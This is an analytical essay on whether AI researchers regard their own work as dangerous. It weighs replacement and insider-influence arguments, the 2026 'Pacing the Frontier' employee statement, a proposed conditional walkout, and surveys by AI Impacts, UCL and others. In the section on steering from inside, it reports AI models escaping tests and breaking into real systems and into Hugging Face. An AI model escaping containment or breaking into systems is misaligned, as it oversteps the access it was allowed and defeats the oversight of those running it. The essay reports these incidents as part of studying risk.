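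So she can truthfully say that her work is much safer than the field's average, but not that it is harmless. With eight billion lives at stake, a risk of one in 90,000 still means about 89,000 deaths on average. The one-in-90,000 figure depends on the invented success rate of nine in ten. If experts sort no better than chance, her risk is back at one in 10,000. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to learn from, as insurers do with fires.

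After sorting, each of the 100 researchers whose projects look close to the frontier has a 9 in 100 chance of running a dangerous project, nine times as high as when nobody could tell the projects apart. Most research may be harmless, but the reasoning that reassures the student counts against these researchers, and they need a different argument if they want to carry on.

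## The case for continuing with work that may be dangerous

Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from an enormous amount of text. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of frontier companies. In a comment added to his signature, he wrote that his team trains the base models behind Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and that a rapid acceleration in capabilities "might be dangerous for society", but he did not say that he would stop.

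People in Joseph's position can defend staying by arguing that AI's benefits outweigh the danger, that someone less careful would take their job, or that a worried person can do more good inside a company than outside it.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

Many employees at frontier AI labs who want the option of slowing down still expect AI to do enormous good. One OpenAI employee who signed the statement reassured followers who favour faster progress that they were all "on the side of eliminating death and disease". The blogger thezvi collected this and other posts by signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

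About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is far more than anyone can promise, each year of delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. But with eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it made extinction more than 0.75 percentage points less likely. A smaller reduction would be enough for anyone who also counts people not yet born.

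People disagree about how much a year's pause would help, because that depends on what anyone could do with the time. One commentator whom thezvi quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. This commentator now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome, because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers much faster. Someone who thinks safety research can only advance alongside more capable models will expect less from a pause.

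The benefits of advanced AI are a good reason to build it eventually, but a much weaker reason to build it as fast as possible. A researcher who improves training mostly affects how soon it is built.

### Would someone else do it?

A commenter on Grace's post who disagreed with the "baddies" line argued that a worried researcher who quits is replaced by one "who cares even less about alignment". On this view, quitting either makes no difference or does harm. The commenter applied the same argument to companies, saying that somebody will build the dangerous system first and that it could be somebody worse than OpenAI.

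The replacement fraction is the share of a researcher's contribution that others would supply if she stopped. If her work would bring dangerous AI forward by ten days and the replacement fraction is 0.9, stopping would delay it by one day.

The commenter claims that if a researcher quits, others will do the work, and that they will do it more dangerously. The first claim alone makes quitting pointless but not harmful. Quitting does harm only if the successor's carelessness adds more danger than is avoided by leaving some of the work undone. If the successor does 80% of the work she would have done, each piece has to be more than 1.25 times as dangerous as hers (1 divided by 0.8). If the successor does half, each piece has to be more than twice as dangerous. That could well be true of the person who decides whether a model is safe to release. It is harder to believe of someone who makes training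 2% faster, since the speed-up is much the same whoever finds it.

The commenter offered no measurement of the replacement fraction, and there are reasons to think it is often well below 1. A company has usually hired the candidate it liked best, so a replacement tends to be somewhat worse and takes time to find. The replacement also tends to come from another AI job, which leaves a vacancy there. That vacancy passes from employer to employer until someone enters the field from outside or a position stays empty. Anthropic might fill a position within a week while the field is still one researcher short.

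The fraction is probably lowest for people with rare skills, such as those who have run very large training runs. The commenter allowed for them, but only if they think catastrophe is certain, want nothing more than to postpone it, and are far more skilled than persuasive. This seems too narrow. Someone who thinks catastrophe is avoidable also has reason to postpone it, because the extra time might allow people to avoid it. The argument is therefore least convincing for senior researchers, whose departure would hurt a company most.

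AI may be making all researchers easier to replace. Joseph wrote that models do more of his team's work every month, including the design and analysis of experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud no longer writes code and gives Claude high-level instructions. A company that loses a researcher may increasingly use computing power instead of hiring a successor. The main worry would then be who checks the model's work, rather than whether the successor is less scrupulous.

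A researcher who uses the replacement argument to discount the danger of her work also has to discount its benefits. If others would supply 90% of her contribution, they would supply 90% of the good in it too, including any cures. Replacement shrinks her share of both the good and the harm, so it doesn't turn harmful work into useful work unless her successor would be worse.

Some moral views reject the replacement argument even when others would do all of the same work anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who judges actions only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams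 objected that this answer treats George's own commitments as just one more item to weigh. On a view like his, a researcher has a special responsibility for what she does herself, even if others would do the same in her place. Joseph Rotblat's colleagues finished the atomic bomb after he left the project, but that hardly shows that he should have stayed.

A critic would say that George keeps his own conscience clear while other people suffer the consequences. If his successor really would produce deadlier weapons, those consequences may be serious, and few people think consequences are morally irrelevant. The replacement argument is strongest when the successor would clearly be worse. A researcher who cannot say how her successor would be worse has only the much weaker argument that she makes no difference.

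### Can people steer from inside?

A worried employee may hope to change what the company does. Alignment researchers at a frontier laboratory can study the most capable models before release, and colleagues are more likely to listen to them than to a protester outside. These researchers may also be the first to see that something has gone wrong.

The incidents of summer 2026 give this argument mixed support. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems on three occasions, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the company at first attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failures, but paid more attention to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness after finding a fourth incident. Outsiders would have struggled to identify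 those flaws without the company's records.

But insiders did not always notice first. OpenAI models also escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

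How much someone can do to make AI development safer also depends on their job. A person who tests models for dangerous behaviour contributes by doing the job well, but someone in pretraining is employed to make models more capable and has to make up for that through whatever influence they have in meetings. Even safety staff work within limits they do not set. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that competition seems to make all the laboratories minimize their work on catastrophic risks.

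An insider's influence also lasts only as long as the job. A company might dismiss a safety researcher for breaking confidentiality rules if she shares a worrying test result with an outside evaluator. The company may have good reasons for those rules, but her dismissal could still make her colleagues more reluctant to report bad news. Someone who stays to influence the company's work should allow for this risk when estimating how much they will achieve.

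This argument justifies staying whatever the company does, unless the people who rely on it can name both a decision that their presence has changed, or is likely to change, and something that would make them leave. Rotblat's colleagues, who put off the debate until after the first test, had no such condition for leaving.

### What researchers told interviewers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that take over AI research. Twenty called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their main worries were that it would make every other risk worse (18 interviews) and that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it (17 interviews).

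Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Frontier staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas, and most of the participants with little concern about the risk were academics. Still, 20 of the 25 held the majority view, so at least four of the nine academics must have shared it.

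The groups also work in different cultures. Everyone from a frontier company described regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, and one said the leaders encouraged them. A doctoral student said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One explanation is that frontier staff have watched objections fail as their models improved. Participants also suggested that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics added that the companies need to impress investors. All of these may be true, and we can't determine from interviews how much each one matters.

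The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. They asked early participants to suggest others who had thought deeply about the subject or would disagree with them. This brought in some critics, but researchers who think the whole subject is silly are unlikely to spend 40 to 60 minutes discussing it.

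The interviews show even less about whether researchers think their own work is dangerous. The 14 main questions cover people's motives, what their colleagues think and how to reduce the risks, but none is about whether the participant's own research adds to the danger. The team looked for authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research, so some of the 25 participants may be working on automating research, which most of them fear.

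### Asking for the means to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* applied something like the replacement argument to companies and countries. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need to buy time. But each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and nobody yet has the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories therefore asked the US government to help develop those tools.

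The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself, and wanted a third party to support it when the time came.

A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), a press release from a US congressman who supported the request. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided early counts by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages are not shares of researchers, because the signatories include recruiters and salespeople, and the LinkedIn totals presumably do too.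 Employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree with the request.

Signing also seems to have taken little courage, at least at the two companies with the most signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the July copy signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them saw a risk in signing.

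Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the signatories had understated the danger. In a reply that thezvi quotes, he compared AI to a bridge whose experts disagree over whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 90%. He argued that someone would close such a bridge at once, and that its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. But milder wording probably attracted more signatures, and it allowed people to sign even if they do not think today's work is dangerous. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, though automated research could make it so over the next couple of years.

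A signature therefore mostly reflects a cautious judgement about the field. A few of the comments come closer to the signatory's own work. Swante Scholz of Google wrote on the list of *Pacing the Frontier* that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. He was judging his employer, and may think his own job there is harmless. Geoff Penington of OpenAI went further in a post that thezvi quotes. He wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". He seems uneasy about succeeding at the work itself. But only 70 of the 1,134 signatories on the July copy of the list had left a comment, and most of those wrote about the race, governments or society.

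### One who left and one who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI, so he could not easily have called his research irrelevant to frontier models. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Because resigning cost him money, it is better evidence of what he believes than his signature is.

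He worried that Anthropic would compromise safety later, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight, but he did not accuse it of having done so already. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the replacement argument can intensify the race, because each company that speeds up to stop a less careful rival from getting there first gives that rival a reason to do the same.

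Coxon's departure also exposed a gap in the replacement argument, since counting only the lost research would miss most of the effect he had. Anthropic could hire someone else to do his research, but that person could not take his place as a witness. His first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also urged other researchers to consider "taking this moment to call for different conditions". A researcher who leaves quietly can't expect any of this, and later resignations may attract less attention.

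Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said that Coxon was right but stayed at the company. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, and is "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, concluded that he had accepted the argument, which Coxon rejected, that stopping would leave frontier AI development to whoever worries least. This is her interpretation, since in the posts she quotes, Hubinger gives his views on the danger and on Anthropic but does not say why he continues to work there.

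Coxon and Hubinger may not disagree, because Coxon's job was to make models more capable and Hubinger's is to make them safe. Someone who accepted everything both men wrote could think that Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger is right to stay. Hubinger's critics can reply that his presence also makes Anthropic look safer, which could help it recruit people for pretraining. It is hard to judge from outside whether this effect outweighs the benefits of his team's research.

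Others have left one company for another. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the July list shows him at Anthropic. A researcher can therefore resign over objections to an employer without thinking that frontier research is wrong. Stanciuc reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, but Coxon's complaint that "neither company is acting responsibly" was still about the companies. He didn't single out his own experiments as dangerous, and he might have been willing to do similar work under better conditions.

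Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports. The day before, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing the frontier, which he wrote did not mean halting model training or technical progress. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary. Both men think the danger is real, but they disagree about how much anyone should give up to reduce it.

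### A promise to stop together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, addresses the replacement argument. It suggests that researchers pledge to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier company sign the same pledge. It leaves both numbers open. The organisers would keep the names secret until enough people had signed.

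The plan covered seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without identifying the companies, so that signatories could see when the time to act was near. They could then take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety work. The author modelled the plan on biologists' voluntary halt to research on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

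The replacement fraction can be lower when many researchers quit at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose only 1,000 people in the world can do a certain kind of frontier research, all equally well. The companies employ 900 of them, and the other 100 would take a job if one came up. If one researcher quits, her employer hires one of the 100 and loses almost nothing. If 400 quit at once, the companies can replace at most 100 of them, so the replacement fraction for the group is no higher than 0.25.

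The pledge also deals with the worry about a less careful rival, because it takes effect only if the rival's employees stop as well. A researcher who says "I would stop if the others did" can sign without risking a sacrifice that achieves nothing. If she still refuses, she must have some other reason for staying.

A researcher who doesn't sign the pledge may have a good reason. The author points out that people who walk out could lose their jobs, and that foreign staff in the US on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face more than the loss of a job. Others may not sign because they think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or that their own work isn't dangerous. The author wants to begin by surveying employees at frontier AI companies on whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what stands in the way. Their answers would be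 better evidence of how they judge their own work than their estimates of the probability of extinction, because the question is about what they would do.

A conditional promise works only if people prefer to stop once the others have stopped. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the rest do. In a true prisoner's dilemma, everyone has a reason to sign the promise and then break it. That may describe companies, which could gain a great deal while their rivals were idle, and Nolan reports that they want a way to verify that any slowdown is happening. Worried researchers may be in a different position, because if they fear extinction, they gain little by continuing alone.

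The pledge also has practical problems. The author has no sure way to confirm that someone works at a frontier company without alerting the employer, and was looking for somebody else to run the project. If N were 50 at a company with several thousand researchers, the walkout might make the news without slowing anything down. Staff at the less careful companies would also have to join. One commenter estimated that those companies were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff. In July, thezvi had noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the employers of people who signed the much milder statement.

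The same commenter's deeper objection was that a walkout may not slow progress much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* replied that the companies still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. Models already design and analyse experiments for Joseph's team, so a walkout would probably achieve more now than in a few years.

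## What researchers say about the risks of the field

A majority of respondents to the November 2026 survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is the newest evidence that AI researchers are uneasy about where their field is going. Sandle took it as a sign that worry about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

Opinion seems to have been milder two years earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers in summer 2024 and found that four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). Many people who oppose top speed would also oppose a slowdown, so a majority for slowing or stopping is a much stronger result. Some of the difference may come from who took each survey and how each team worded its question.

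A researcher might want a slowdown to protect jobs, or to give courts and schools time to adapt, and still think talk of extinction is silly. Support for a slowdown therefore doesn't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone has to ask them for a probability, as AI Impacts has done since 2016.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2022 AI Impacts heard from 738 people who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. For the 2023 survey it added three more conferences and a journal, and heard from nearly four times as many people. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML, so comparing the two surveys is reasonable.

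In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher put a 5% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. That estimate held steady even though researchers changed their minds about when machines might be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 they gave even odds that this would be possible by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023 it was 2047.

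Perhaps most researchers think the outcome hardly depends on the date. Or perhaps many people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. Critics of the survey often say that people with little practice in using probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller, such as 0.01%. If many of them do, the median is too high. But this can't easily explain the respondents who gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In the 2023 post that started the "baddies" argument, Grace reported that their share had tripled, from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

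This change did not affect the median because the median depends only on the middle answer. If researchers stand in a line from the least to the most worried, the median is the answer of the person halfway along, and it stays at 5% even if everyone further up the line switches to 100%. The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by the number of people, so higher answers from the most worried researchers raise it. In 2022 the mean was 14%. The 9% of respondents who gave at least 50% must have contributed at least 4.5 of those 14 points (0.09 × 50), or about a third.

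The gap was wider in 2023, when AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard University. These two figures show how divided researchers were. The less worried half gave answers of 5% or less, which added at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have added at least 13.7 points, so their answers averaged at least 27.4%.

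The median describes a typical researcher better than the mean does. The mean is also reasonable to use if the answers are forecasts and nobody knows whose is best, because it gives every answer the same weight. But someone who hears only "5%" might think researchers agree on that figure, when in fact they disagree.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts tests whether small changes in a question change the answers. In 2023 every respondent answered the question about five long-run outcomes, and each also received one of three randomly assigned versions of the direct question. One version covered only the next hundred years. Grace reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, that the median answer was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other.

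The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction varied more, from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Because the choice of question determines whether this is a majority, it is safer to say that a large minority of researchers, and perhaps half, see at least that much risk.

Wording had a much larger effect on other answers in the same survey. Respondents who were asked when human-level machines would be 50% likely said in 17 years, on average. Others were asked for the probability by fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. By comparison, the answers about extinction are fairly stable, but they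 could still share a bias because all four questions mention extinction.

Many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48), gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

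The 2023 survey also covered self-improving AI, which now worries many people at frontier laboratories. AI Impacts described the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. But on a separate question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

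AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In a July forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for surveys newer than the 2023 one, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Three months later, she still described them as coming soon in her methods post, and the 2023 figures seem to remain the latest in the series. Those figures are old for this subject, because respondents answered before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and long before AI began doing a substantial part of the research at frontier laboratories.

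### Few researchers put extinction first

The UCL survey is often contrasted with these results. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered, "Our survey suggests not".

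That answer goes too far, because researchers can worry seriously about a risk without it being their greatest worry. Suppose 100 researchers all give a 10% chance to extinction and a 90% chance to AI-generated lies doing serious damage to elections. If each names the harm they think most likely, all 100 name the lies, and a survey like UCL's would put existential risk at 0%. The AI Impacts median for extinction would be 10%. Now suppose three researchers are nearly certain of extinction and the other 97 think it impossible. The UCL figure would be 3%, and the AI Impacts median would be zero. Most people would consider the first group more frightened, but it would have the lower UCL figure.

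Researchers may also see a risk but not worry about it because it seems far off. For example, a researcher might give human-level machines a 10% chance of ending in disaster but not expect such machines for 150 years.

Still, someone who vividly believed in a 10% chance of everyone dying would probably mention it when asked for their greatest worry. Few did, which suggests that many respondents in the AI Impacts data gave probabilities when asked but seldom think about them otherwise. Yoshua Bengio described something similar when he said he had understood the argument for AI risk years before he took in what it meant for his own career. On this reading, both surveys are accurate, since many researchers accept that the field might end in catastrophe but few are preoccupied with it.

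The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 by hand and placed each in up to three of 51 categories. The largest category, malicious use, held only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). If each answer had gone into only one category, the average category would have held about 2% of them, so 3% is not unusually small. A separate category, "alignment and control", held 4.0%. One respondent in it worried about AI systems making high-stakes decisions when nobody knows whether they are aligned with human interests. Some people in that category may have had catastrophe in mind, though most of the arguments about control also apply to much smaller accidents.

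When the team offered a list of harms instead, researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey by the Office for National Statistics. The two groups differed far more about benefits. In the public survey, 36% thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

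### Seeing large risks and large benefits

UCL reports that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Tech Brew breaks this down into 54% who saw more benefit than risk and 33% who saw about as much of each. Another 9% saw more risk, so 42% (33% plus 9%) thought the risks were at least as large as the benefits.

It is hard to know what the middle group meant. A researcher who expects AI to make little difference would call its risks and benefits roughly equal, and so would one who expects both to be extreme. Bao and colleagues (2025) separated these views in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists. As O'Donovan and colleagues report, Bao's team used latent profile analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, with 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, 28.8% were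 labelled ambiguous, 9.5% were sceptical, and only 0.2% were indifferent.

Scientists, who know more about AI than the public, were about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits in it (21.2% of the public did). Some of these scientists may have been worried about surveillance or bias rather than extinction or losing control of AI. But Bao and colleagues' result is consistent with AI Impacts' finding that a third of its respondents were optimistic and still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

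In AAAI's survey, 77% of respondents prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. This is weak evidence that researchers fear the risks, since the first option is easy to agree with and respondents didn't have to say how large the risks were.

### Who answered

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL think the AI Impacts survey has little value. They object that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they differ. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing, and reported critics' view that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

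Grace gives two reasons for collecting the numbers, though she does not claim that they are reliable forecasts. First, the answers show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which others used to deny. Second, governments have to rely on some guess about the future when they decide how strictly to regulate AI, so they may as well hear the guesses of well-informed people.

The accuracy of the forecasts matters less for finding out whether researchers believe their field is dangerous, because even a badly calibrated forecast reflects a belief. Headlines that quote only the median hide disagreement, but it is obvious in the full set of answers. A more serious objection is that the wording of the question may create the worry. People asked to divide 100% among five boxes, one of them labelled with human extinction, may put a little in each. But the median was also 5% for the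 direct question, which has no boxes.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts invited around 20,000 people to take the 2023 survey and about 15% did, so the opinions of the other 85% are unknown. If none of them would have given extinction at least a 10% chance, the true share of researchers who would is between 6% and 8%, rather than the 38% to 51% found among respondents. That is unlikely, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

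Grace offers several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should attract some who have no strong feelings about the subject. Extinction first comes up on the third page of questions, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit because of it. Suppose that those who left, and another 5% who skipped the last extinction question, were the least worried people in the survey. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

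She also looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%. This is the most convincing of the replies, but it supports the median better than the mean, which a few very worried people can raise a lot.

The share who gave at least 10% also seems fairly reliable. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. If all of them gave at least 10% and AI Impacts excluded their answers, the range would fall from 38–51% to roughly 31–45%.

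Some differences in who replied would push the results the other way. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who did gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment. Women were about two thirds as likely as average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Women make up only around a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the results much.

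The UCL survey is larger but has a lower response rate. The team sent 99,516 invitations. Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed the answers of the 4,260 who had also given consent. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Counting only the people whose answers it used gives 4.3%, close to the 4% Grace uses when she compares the two surveys. She cites a review of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. UCL offered no payment, and Grace found no sign that the team had checked how non-respondents differed from respondents.

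Her complaint that UCL was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey seems less fair, at least for the March 2026 version of the paper. That version lists the four subject categories and the dates from which the team took its papers, and says that the team invited authors at random. UCL's population is broader than AI Impacts', with people in 92 countries, and a quarter of the respondents did not describe their job as mostly involving AI. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the leading conferences, where many new machine-learning methods appear, so its results probably deserve more weight on what the people developing those methods believe. UCL's results give a better picture of everyone who does research with or about AI.

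Both are far more representative than a group of people who come forward because they care about the subject. At the Harvard event, the audience's mean answer to the extinction question was 50.5% before the discussion, and the median was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between these answers and the 2023 survey's to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey.

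Specialists in AI risk give alarming numbers too, but partly because they are answering a different question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which panelists answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A few very bad cyberattacks might cause such a loss without killing anyone, so an expert could expect several of these catastrophes by 2030 and still give human extinction a chance of well under 5%.

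## What researchers say about their own work

Survey teams have asked thousands of researchers how dangerous AI is, but hardly anyone has asked them how dangerous their own projects are. The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 and the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* were about frontier development in general. The plan for a conditional walkout, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, cites earlier surveys as proof that researchers have safety concerns, but those concerns were about AI rather than the respondents' own experiments. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have collected the same people's ratings of the catastrophic risk from both the field and their own work.

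Any claim about whether researchers exempt themselves therefore has to rely on answers to other questions. The closest questions are about the misuse of language technology, willingness to switch to alignment research, and work on weapons.

### Misuse of language research

In spring 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the survey, and the team analysed only their responses. Most were academics, with doctoral students the largest group, and most worked in Europe or North America.

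Of 48 researchers surveyed, a majority thought their field was vulnerable to dual use, and 37 (77%) said dual use was somewhat or very important to their own research. Most therefore did not exempt their own work, at least when the danger was misuse. But only 22 (46%) said they often or always thought about how their research might be misused, so at least 15 of the 37 who called dual use important did not often think about misuse.

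Those 15 or more people don't necessarily half know that they are doing wrong, though the accusers could read them that way. People can consider something important and rarely think about it, as drivers do with brakes. They can also consider misuse important to their research without believing that the research is dangerous. Some of the respondents worked on the ethics of language technology, and misuse would be important to them because it is what they study.

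In the same survey, almost a third of respondents (31.8%) said they took no steps to prevent misuse. Others limited access to their data and code, discussed the risks in their papers, or turned down certain sources of funding. Respondents mostly thought about misuse early, while developing an idea, talking to colleagues or writing the paper, and much less after submitting it, when they could still decide whether to release the code.

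Choosing a safe topic is the precaution most relevant to whether researchers exempt themselves. In the survey, 22.7% picked tasks they thought were less prone to misuse, or declined projects when they were uneasy about how others would use the results. Someone who has done this has a good reason to rate her own work as safer than the field. If many researchers choose their topics this way, a survey could find a large gap between how they rate the field and how they rate their own work, even if nobody was deceiving themselves.

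### Ratings for the field and for people's own tasks

Kaffee and colleagues nearly measured that gap. They asked respondents to rate how vulnerable the whole field was to dual use, from "not vulnerable at all" to "very vulnerable". Respondents also listed the tasks they worked on, 180 different ones in all, and rated each on the same scale. But the paper does not compare each person's rating of the field with the ratings they gave their own tasks. It charts the field ratings separately and averages the task ratings for each of 13 subfields that had at least three answers. Eight of those averages are shown below, on a scale where 5 is the most vulnerable.

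| Subfield | Average rating of own tasks | Misuses that respondents named |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of language processing | 4.3 | crime, oppression, manipulation |
| Computational social science | 4.0 | surveillance, manipulation, oppression |
| Text generation | 3.8 | crime, bullying, manipulation and others |
| Machine translation | 3.3 | surveillance, crime |
| Machine learning for language processing | 3.2 | military use, manipulation, oppression |
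| Interpretability (explaining how models work) | 3.0 | making biased systems look fair, manipulation |
| Information extraction | 2.8 | censorship, surveillance |
| Searching and mining text | 2.7 | surveillance |

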